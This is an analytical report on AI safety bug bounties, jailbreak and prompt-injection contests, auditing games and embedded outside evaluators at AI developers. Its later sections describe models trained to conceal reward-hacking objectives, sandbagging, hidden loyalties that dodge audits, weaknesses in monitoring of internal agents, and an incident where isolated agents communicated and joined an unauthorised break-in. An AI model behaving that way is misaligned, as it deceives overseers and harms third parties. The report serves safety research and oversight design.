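| GitHub | May 2026 | Requires a working demonstration of each bug |
| Cantina | By 2026 | Takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output |

Some strict rules are not a response to AI. Sherlock, another platform, has withheld payments since July 2023 from people with too few valid reports. But the recent rules have made participation more demanding even for people who find real flaws. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

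### When entry rules pay for themselves

These rules save a company some triage work, but they may also drive away people who would have found a serious flaw before an attacker did. Oyama and colleagues weigh the two effects by adding them to a version of Gal-Or and colleagues' race in which each person's effort depends on how hard rivals search.

Each researcher now faces a fixed cost of taking part, *f*, which represents the deposit, the time needed to prepare a demonstration or the burden of any other rule. Researchers join until the net gain from searching just covers *f*. Attackers don't submit reports, so they don't face this cost and their number stays the same. The company also pays *β* times the researchers' total effort to process reports, where *β* combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports that a unit of effort produces.

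In the main example, there are ten attackers, a severe flaw remains half the time, an attack costs the company 30 units of money, and the bounty is 20.46. New rules raise *f* from 0.1285 to 0.1750, and the number of expert researchers falls from 25.81 to 8.79 (the model allows fractions of a person). Those who stay face fewer rivals and each work about 17% harder, but total expert effort still falls by 60%, from about 9.25 to 3.68.

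Attackers face less competition, and the paper's figures imply that their chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises from about 58% to 81%. The company's expected losses from attacks rise by about 3.6 and it saves about 2.4 on bounties, so the rules leave it 1.177 worse off if triage is free. If triage is expensive, the savings from handling fewer reports can make up for this loss, as the next table shows.

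| Triage burden, *β* | Cost before the rules | Cost after the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |
| 0.2 | 14.950 | 15.013 | +0.062 |
| 0.4 | 16.801 | 15.748 | −1.053 |
| 0.6 | 18.651 | 16.483 | −2.168 |

The rules save about 5.58*β* in triage, so they become worthwhile when 5.58*β* exceeds 1.177, or when *β* exceeds about 0.211. At that threshold, the company in the example was spending a little under half as much on triage as on bounties before the rules came in, which gives a rough idea of how heavy the triage burden must be to justify the rules.

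The more a company stands to lose from an attack, the heavier its triage burden must be to justify the same rules. The break-even *β* is 0.118 if an attack costs 10 and 0.849 if it costs 100. When an attack costs 100, no expert researchers remain after the rules are introduced, because the bounty no longer covers the cost of taking part.

These results assume that the company keeps its bounty fixed. If it can adjust the bounty, the rules never help it in the main example, because it could get fewer reports by paying less. With a *β* of 0.2, the best bounty rises from 17.34 to 19.67 after the rules take effect. The number of experts still falls from about 15 to 6, and the company's cost rises from 14.558 to 14.993.

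Oyama and colleagues cite the weak response to pay on HackerOne as a further reason to doubt that companies can undo the damage with higher bounties. Google's experience suggests a stronger response to pay, at least among the experts who find the most valuable flaws.

### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest gap in the calculation is that it leaves out junk reports. In the model, only experts who are really searching submit reports, and each report costs the same to process. Real entry rules also stop worthless reports, which is why they exist, and Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this benefit. Including it could easily change the answer. When *β* is 0.2, the rules cost the company just 0.062, so they would be worthwhile if blocking junk reports saved more than that. Even if genuine reports cost nothing to process, a saving of more than 1.177 would be enough.

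The model may also overstate the danger from attackers. In the main example, attackers find more than half of severe flaws first, although they exploit only a few per cent of all software flaws that become public. When Oyama and colleagues changed the attackers' gain so that attackers were first between 5% and 50% of the time, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The harm would be even smaller if attackers and researchers looked for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which someone else found fewer than 1% of the flaws within 90 days, but about 40% over 14 years.

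The rules mostly don't apply to attackers, although some may also have accounts as researchers. Similarly, a person who wants to misuse an AI developer's model doesn't need to pay a deposit or submit a report.

A company can't work out its own *β* from its records, but Oyama and colleagues suggest a simpler test. The rules have certainly helped if they save more on triage and bounties than the cost of one successful attack multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. Suppose the rules save $100,000 a year and the company receives three fewer valid severe reports. In the worst case, attackers find and exploit all three flaws, so the rules have helped if an attack costs the company less than about $33,000. If an attack costs more, the test is inconclusive.

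The success rate of active researchers can be a misleading measure. In the main example, each remaining expert's chance of being first to a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even as attackers succeed more often. Counting actual attacks is not much better, because the company would need to observe about 112 breaches to detect the rise in successful attacks, compared with about 13 reports to detect the fall in reporting.

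Oyama and colleagues would prefer a filter that removes worthless reports without discouraging people who submit good ones. Such a filter is hard to build because wrongly rejecting good reports makes honest work less rewarding.

The choice of barrier matters most for outsiders whose knowledge differs from the staff's. The protein crystallographer described by Jeppesen and Lakhani, who solved a problem that a company's toxicologists could not, might have had no record on a bug bounty platform. A rule like the one at Node.js would turn away a chemist with no such record who had found a dangerous flaw in an AI model, while Immunefi's limit on new researchers would let the chemist report it the same day. Someone who already knew how the system worked could meet a demand for a working demonstration more easily than an outsider could.

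## Whom do AI companies and institutes admit, and what have their programmes found?

AI companies set different entry rules for different kinds of flaw. Almost anyone can report that an AI agent leaked private data or took a harmful action, but people who want to test whether a model will help with a biological weapon usually have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Open contests have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Companies have published much less about what their standing bounties have found.

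### Current programmes and their terms

OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways of evading account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some jailbreaks, and in July OpenAI (2026) made its biology campaign permanent.

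Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also mainly about biology. It pays for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful questions. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, is closer to an ordinary software bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* and SecurityWeek reported its rates at launch. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute offered to pay people to build tests of dangerous capabilities, so its programme isn't a safety bounty in the usual sense.

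*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the three companies' programmes and gives the number of reports OpenAI had rewarded.

| Programme | Who may take part | Secrecy | What it pays for | Most it pays | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | No terms in the announcement | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | No maximum in the announcement | Six rewarded reports by about mid-2026 |
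| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts; the form asks for name, affiliation and experience | Non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even repaired flaws | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | None in the rules; some for earlier rounds |
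| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Outside researchers | Reasonable notice before publication | Harmful actions, data leaks and other security problems in AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Over $430,000 paid for AI flaws by October 2025 |
| AI Security Institute evaluation bounty (closed) | Individuals and organisations with an accepted proposal | No terms in the announcement | Tests of autonomous AI systems, and software that helps AI agents perform better | About £15,000 a task, more for exceptional work | None in the announcement |

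The public pages for the OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Security Institute programmes do not mention staff, contractors or relatives. Those people may still be barred, because participants may also have to accept separate agreements or the rules of a platform such as HackerOne. OpenAI's biology form asks for an applicant's affiliation, so the company could reject its own contractors case by case. A former employee who reads only the public pages can't tell whether their report would qualify.

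Google's rewards depend on both the product and the kind of flaw. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. An attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in less important products. Published rates like these reduce an insider's advantage. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty, however, lists the kinds of flaw the company wants but not what each would earn.

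Anthropic reduces insiders' advantage by sharing its list of harmful questions with accepted participants, so they know what a successful jailbreak has to do. But it still sets the exact payment using an internal grading rubric, which some of its staff presumably know. Anthropic also gives participants free use of a model with its latest safeguards, which lowers the cost of searching for jailbreaks.

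Anthropic's rules also leave more room for latecomers than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of its questions. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so someone who joins late can still earn a large reward.

The AI Security Institute did more to protect people from unpaid work. It asked for test designs first, and gave applicants whose designs it accepted £2,000 for computing. It then expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or between £3,000 and £15,000 for a successful task. More people were interested than the institute had expected, and it extended the deadline by two weeks.

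According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's safety bounty began in July 2025 and had rewarded six reports by the time the post was written. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that the most likely explanation for these modest results is that OpenAI's systems are already robust, but that too few people may know about the programme, or the company may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The number of rewards doesn't show which explanation is right, because a programme could pay for six reports whether it received ten in total or rejected a thousand.

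Google's larger total of more than $430,000 covers the period since the start of an earlier programme for reports of abuse. Like the records of Google's software bounties, it doesn't show what staff would have found on their own.

### What the large contests found

Time-limited contests have produced much fuller published results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge, which placed 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one, the model acted as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's information. Participants succeeded repeatedly against every model and for every kind of behaviour the contest targeted.

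A later Gray Swan contest tested indirect attacks, in which hostile instructions reach an AI agent through material it reads, such as an email. In most cases, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. CAISI's published figures on 13 models come from the same results.

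Anthropic held an open contest in February 2025 to test safeguards against questions about weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results. The last column of the table is the prize money divided by the number of participants.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money | Prize money per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
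| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 attacks | $171,800 | About $86 |
| Gray Swan, indirect attacks | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 attacks | $40,000 | About $86 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | Four winning teams | $55,000 | About $162 |

Rethink Priorities estimates that traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. The Gray Swan contests attracted fewer people per dollar, but participants made roughly 900 attempts each in the first contest and 585 in the second. Other contests have drawn many people with small prizes. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 registrations for a $10,000 pool, or about $16 per registration, although people who register don't always take part.

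About 3% of attempts succeeded in each Gray Swan contest. In the second, the rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models to attack, so one model could have faced better attackers than another. Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit this by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order. Most models attracted 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate.

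The rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would often have to find this out first, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for the kind of attack they tested.

A contest with 8,648 successful attacks has also found fewer than 8,648 separate flaws. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to that of another attack on the same model in the same scenario. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so participants could succeed many times by adapting one idea. Successes also came at a steady rate throughout the contest, whereas reports to software bounties tend to fall as the easy bugs run out. The steady rate could mean that many flaws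 remained, or that participants kept reusing what had worked. The counts are useful for comparing models but are a much weaker measure of how many new weaknesses the sponsors learned of.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. The rules of the 2025 contest also concentrated the prize money. Gray Swan reserved $45,000 for the 100 people with the most successful attacks overall, about 5% of those who took part. Another $41,000 went to the top 40 or 60 in each of the first three waves, who may often have been the same people. Participants were paid only once their winnings reached $100, so someone who earned only $5 per successful attack, the share in Gray Swan's example, would have needed 20 successful attacks to be paid.

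Gray Swan set aside $5,000 for newcomers, paying $100 to each of the first 50 to succeed. It also offered the ten most successful participants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. A contest can therefore help an institute recruit outsiders, even if their attacks reveal little that its staff didn't already know.

The indirect-attack contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* a $300,000 challenge for people of all backgrounds, with what it called its largest prize pool yet. If turnout per dollar matches that of the two earlier contests, about 3,500 people will take part.

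### Who turns up and who wins

Organisers can't always predict which experts will come. In March 2025, the research organisation Palisade held a contest to test how well AI agents could hack. Teams entered agents that competed against human teams to solve 20 security puzzles. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe how they recruited the AI teams in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

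| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups building AI for hacking | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI developers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the startups did not reply, although Petrov and Volkov had expected them to want the publicity. They suggest that these companies already had customers or could prove themselves through established bug bounties. CAI, the startup that came uninvited, did best of the AI teams, solving 19 puzzles and coming 20th among 403 registered teams. It had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, but an individual who had spent 17 hours also solved 19.

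Palisade then entered a harder competition with 62 puzzles. CAI solved 20 of them, while the best of Palisade's own agents solved five. If Palisade had relied on its own staff, it would have badly underestimated what AI could do. Much of the gap arose because Palisade hadn't built its agents to interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required. Staff could have corrected that, but the contest gave Palisade a better estimate without waiting for a fix.

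Open entry doesn't guarantee a wide mix of winners. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes that paid people outside the host organisation to look for bias in AI systems. Four were open to the public, with prize pools of between $7,000 and $24,000, but most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often related to AI. The US Department of Defense advertised its contest as requiring no coding experience, but a security professional won it.

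A list of winners can't show whether people from other backgrounds entered and lost or never entered. The type of task probably matters. A contest about where to plant trees, held by the non-profit Humane Intelligence, had technical categories and one for written arguments. The seven winners included engineers, computer scientists and someone with a background in ecology and sustainable development.

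Scoring rules can also affect which flaws people look for. In Twitter's 2021 contest on bias in its image-cropping tool, judges gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, argued that this discouraged people from looking for bias against small groups, according to Kucenko and colleagues. Microsoft's contest instead gave bonus points for solving levels that few other teams had solved. This rewards people for working on problems that others find hard, but Bavly and colleagues showed that a large enough bonus can draw people away from more important areas.

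### Why biology programmes vet applicants

Someone who succeeds in a biology programme may obtain detailed, dangerous information and a method of getting more. The list of test questions could also be useful to someone who intends harm. A company that lets anyone enter must therefore trust everyone who succeeds, including people it knows nothing about.

Anthropic forbids participants to publish the questions. They also need its permission to publish any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed the weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, so publishing a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still put another company's model at risk.

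Google can be less strict about secrecy because it doesn't pay people for making a model produce forbidden content. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, so that it can fix the problem first, but adds that "we buy bugs, not silence". One drawback of strict secrecy is that bounties could, as Rethink Priorities warns, stop people from publishing examples that would alert policymakers to a danger.

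Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards taking applications continuously. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* describes a programme that was invitation-only until August 2024. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) drew participants from a vetted list of trusted specialists and from new applicants. A few weeks later, OpenAI asked applicants to its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) for experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

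Rewards have risen too. Anthropic raised its maximum for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 in 2026, and OpenAI raised its own from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. The crowd model suggests that sponsors should pay more as their safeguards improve and flaws become harder to find. The companies may also have been competing for the same few experts, or have come to see a successful jailbreak as more harmful.

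Anthropic's early results show how hard these flaws can be to find. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. The reward was $15,000 and nobody succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. Even if someone had won the full reward, the participants would have averaged less than $5 an hour.

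In the open contest of February 2025, by contrast, four teams passed all eight levels. HackerOne reports that one used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was nearly universal, and two needed several different jailbreaks. Anthropic had changed both the system and the questions since the test with a smaller group of invited testers, so the difference in results doesn't show which way of choosing participants works better.

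Levermore argues in a report for Rethink Priorities that open testing will become riskier as models become more capable. A person who tests whether a weak model can copy itself across the internet will probably see it fail. The same test on a strong model could release copies that nobody can remove, especially if the tester doesn't use the secure environment that a professional evaluator would. Participants might also share methods that others could use to commit fraud or make a weapon.

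Levermore therefore supported trials in 2023 but not regular bounties on more powerful systems. He recommended that organisers review every year whether public testing had become more dangerous and how much access they could safely give, and that they stop if the risk became too great.

Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find a dangerous use if it exists, so a bounty mainly improves the chance that well-meaning people find it first. HackerOne earns money from bounties, but Gal-Or and colleagues similarly model a race between researchers and attackers. Rice's argument is strongest when the company can act on a report quickly. Levermore doubts that developers can always do this with large AI models, and if they can't, finding a flaw first achieves much less. The argument also does little to reduce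 concern about participants who would never have looked for a dangerous method without a prize.

### Wider entry through a test of skill

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues instead that companies should let more people in, mainly because internal tests will miss some unusual flaws that ordinary users may find by accident. The post proposes advertising bounties inside chatbots and accepting public reports wherever possible, perhaps with an AI model to help grade them. It also argues that the standard for a valid report is too high, because someone trying to build a weapon may need a jailbreak to work only once.

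For private programmes, the post suggests admitting people without a professional record if they can show their skill in a test environment that contains no sensitive information. Applicants would sign a non-disclosure agreement and explain their strategy as they worked. Graders would still reject spam and poor work.

A contest held by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box in September 2025 gives some idea of how well such a test could work. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of 11 tasks. Nearly all of the 217 solved the easiest task, but only 74 solved the hardest.

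According to the published counts, 123 participants solved all ten of the easier tasks, and 72 of them (59%) also solved the hardest. If the organisers had used the ten easier tasks as an entrance test, without requiring a degree or a record on a bug bounty platform, they would have turned away the other 94 active participants (43% of the total), only two of whom solved the hardest task.

The tasks were all similar, though, so doing well on some was bound to predict success on the others. A test based on tricking chatbots might exclude a biologist who could recognise a dangerous answer that a security expert would miss. Companies could set more than one kind of test, or let people apply in pairs.

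A company also can't tell from a skill test whether an applicant would keep a working jailbreak secret. The people who are best at breaking a model's safeguards could do the most harm with what they find, so a company that stopped asking for professional credentials would still need to check who its applicants were. Insiders have an advantage because the developer already knows who they are.

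## What happens when outsiders are given insider knowledge?

A developer can vet outsiders and then share some of what its staff know, such as training data or a list of known weaknesses. Experiments suggest that the right information can help outsiders find flaws they would otherwise miss. But a briefing can also narrow where they look, and developers usually limit what outsiders may tell the public.

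### Searching for a planted flaw

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting faults in how its answers were graded, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that examined it discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later study of auditing methods.

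Four teams are too few to show how much any kind of access helps. With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. If exactly one team had failed by chance, it would have been this team one time in four, whatever set it apart from the others. All four teams also examined the same model, and they might have done better or worse with a different flaw.

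*AuditBench* also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which some models were "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below their ability. Auditors couldn't identify these models from black-box access alone, which shows only their inputs and outputs and is the most that ordinary users have.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors had black-box access to models with a hidden loyalty to a particular party, and were given one of four levels of information. At the three lower levels, none of the five techniques in the main comparison detected the loyalty, even when auditors knew the condition that triggered it. Detection rose modestly at the highest level, where auditors knew whom the model was loyal to. An automated auditing tool did no better at the lower levels. At the highest level, its scores for one model still didn't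 reliably reveal the problem, but people who read the conversations could see it.

The auditors in this experiment needed one particular fact, which the researchers could supply because they had planted the flaw. A developer with a real hidden loyalty in its model wouldn't know that fact either. The developer could share training data or records of odd behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether outsiders could work out the missing fact from those.

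A sponsor could measure the value of a briefing by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its testers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design with AI auditors. In one test, the target model gives hints about a secret word but tries never to reveal it. Some auditors see only a prompt and the model's reply, while others also see information extracted from inside the model. The conditions are otherwise as similar as possible.

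Comparing briefed and unbriefed human teams would be expensive. If briefed teams succeeded 75% of the time and unbriefed teams 25%, a sponsor would need roughly 15 to 20 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human teams also can't repeat a game once they know the answer. AI auditors can, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that their results can be sensitive to the context they receive.

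### How instructions change the results

Even outsiders with no access to internal records usually receive instructions, which pass on some of what the sponsor knows or believes about its system. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 with human testers and 190 automated) and identified 13 ways in which they differed. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what counted as harmful, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

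Feffer and colleagues tested whether such differences matter, using five real sets of instructions for human testers, including one from Gray Swan and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried each one on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

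| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. The drop was larger for one well-protected model, from 13.9% to 5.3%, because explicit requests for dangerous information triggered its safeguards. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7%.

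Changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. These estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. But they suggest that a sponsor can't interpret a count of successful attacks without knowing what testers were trying to do. The four features in the table together explained about 6% of the variation in results. Adding the model under attack, the kind of harm and the original set of instructions raised this only to about 10%.

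The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on detail. Each of the five original sets either included them or didn't, so other differences between the sets could explain the results. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have made refusals more likely, which is less of a concern with human testers. The simulations also had no prizes. These results therefore give sponsors little reason to leave outsiders guessing about what a bounty covers, which can discourage people from taking part.

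Examples seem to help by giving attackers a pattern to copy. They are useful for measuring how well a model resists known attacks, but a sponsor looking for new flaws may prefer testers who don't all start from the same pattern. Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many separate flaws they revealed. They recommend that organisers publish or at least describe their instructions, because an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody looked for.

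### Informing one contestant, both or neither

A briefing can also reveal what a flaw is worth. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests*, ask who should receive that information. In their model, two people compete for a prize that may be large or small, and the higher score wins. The sponsor learns something about the size of the prize and can tell one contestant, both or neither. It can also favor one contestant in the scoring, for example by counting that person's effort double.

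A sponsor that wants the greatest total effort should give the insider knowledge to both contestants or neither, and use the scoring only to cancel out any difference in ability. If Ben has to spend twice as much as Ana to produce the same work, Ana's work should count half as much as his.

If the sponsor cares only about the winner's effort, perhaps because it will use only the best entry, it may instead do better to inform one person and tilt the scoring towards the other. The table applies the model to Ana and Ben when they are equally able, the two possible prizes are equally likely and the sponsor knows for certain which one is on offer.

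| Who knows the prize, and how scoring works | Total effort, $4,000 or $16,000 | Winner's effort, $4,000 or $16,000 | Total effort, $1,000 or $19,000 | Winner's effort, $1,000 or $19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither, equal scoring | $10,000 | $6,667 | $10,000 | $6,667 |
| Only Ana, equal scoring | $7,000 | $5,167 | $5,500 | $4,417 |
| Only Ana, Ben's effort counts double | $8,000 | $6,000 | $9,500 | $7,125 |

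With prizes of $1,000 and $19,000, the unequal arrangement gets the most effort from the winner. When the prize is small, Ana drops out, but Ben keeps working because he doesn't know it is small. When the prize is large, Ana has to do twice as much as Ben to match his score, and may spend up to $19,000. If neither knew the prize, neither would spend more than $10,000.

If two people are equally able and the two possible prizes are equally likely, telling only one person the prize's size helps the sponsor only when the large prize is more than eight times the small one. If one person is less able, a smaller ratio is enough, and the sponsor should inform the weaker person. The sponsor then loses less when the informed person drops out, and the stronger one keeps working whatever the prize.

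In a bounty, an employee may already know how the company values flaws, and the sponsor can't take that knowledge away. If the sponsor doesn't share it with outsiders, the result is the second row of the table, the worst of the three. Publishing it gives the first row. If the information is too sensitive to publish, giving outsiders extra points recovers some of the lost effort. But that many extra points would leave Ana with no expected gain, so even a small cost of entering could keep her out. Ben expects to gain $2,000 with the first pair of prizes and $500 with the second.

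Informing both people can be worse than informing neither. Deng and colleagues also consider a briefing that each person may misread independently. Winning then suggests that the other person may have had worse news about the prize, so both hold back to avoid putting in more effort than the prize is worth. If mistakes are common enough, the sponsor gets more total effort by telling neither. A vague guide to severity could make bounty hunters hold back in the same way.

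The model deals only with information about a prize that somebody always wins. Telling people where a flaw is likely to be can be worthwhile even if it reduces effort, because they may find the flaw sooner.

### Contracted testers and outside reviewers

In OpenAI's published method for outside red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues treat the choice of model version as a major decision. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do before the company restricts it, which can help staff plan, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the finished product shows how all the safeguards work together, including the systems that detect misuse, but users already have access by then.

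OpenAI may tell testers a model's known abilities, limits and safeguards, and the risks it wants them to examine first. When looking for new kinds of risk, it often gives them open-ended instructions instead. Testers of its image generator DALL-E found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

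Some outsiders have also examined the systems that surround a model. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, so this is a more direct example of what access can achieve than most auditing games. But it doesn't show how many of the weaknesses Anthropic's own staff would have found in the same time.

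Outsiders with access to internal records can also explain incidents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An ordinary user could not have discovered this by testing a released model.

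Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. Apollo evaluates AI models and stands to gain from wider access, but its point about timing doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because a bounty on a released product comes too late to prevent harm that has already happened inside the company.

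### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies have since started programmes, but on different terms.

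In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

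OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. The table compares one of these agreements with two of Anthropic's arrangements. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted from OpenAI and Apollo in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

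| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
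| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The other three organisations at OpenAI have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week review, at OpenAI's offices, of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but that Goodfire will also publish some findings.

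Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the access is not what Altman pledged.

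The restriction on conversations may keep assessors from learning about neglected weaknesses. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who knows about a weakness might not want to raise it if OpenAI has to be involved. Documents are a poor substitute, because nobody may have written the weakness down.

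### The costs of sharing

The most obvious risk is a leak. Someone could misuse a leaked jailbreak, and companies also worry about information reaching their rivals. METR has staff inside Anthropic and plans to assess OpenAI's largest training run, so both companies have to trust it with information that the other would value. The risk grows with the number of outsiders a developer briefs, so deep access suits a few evaluators better than an open contest.

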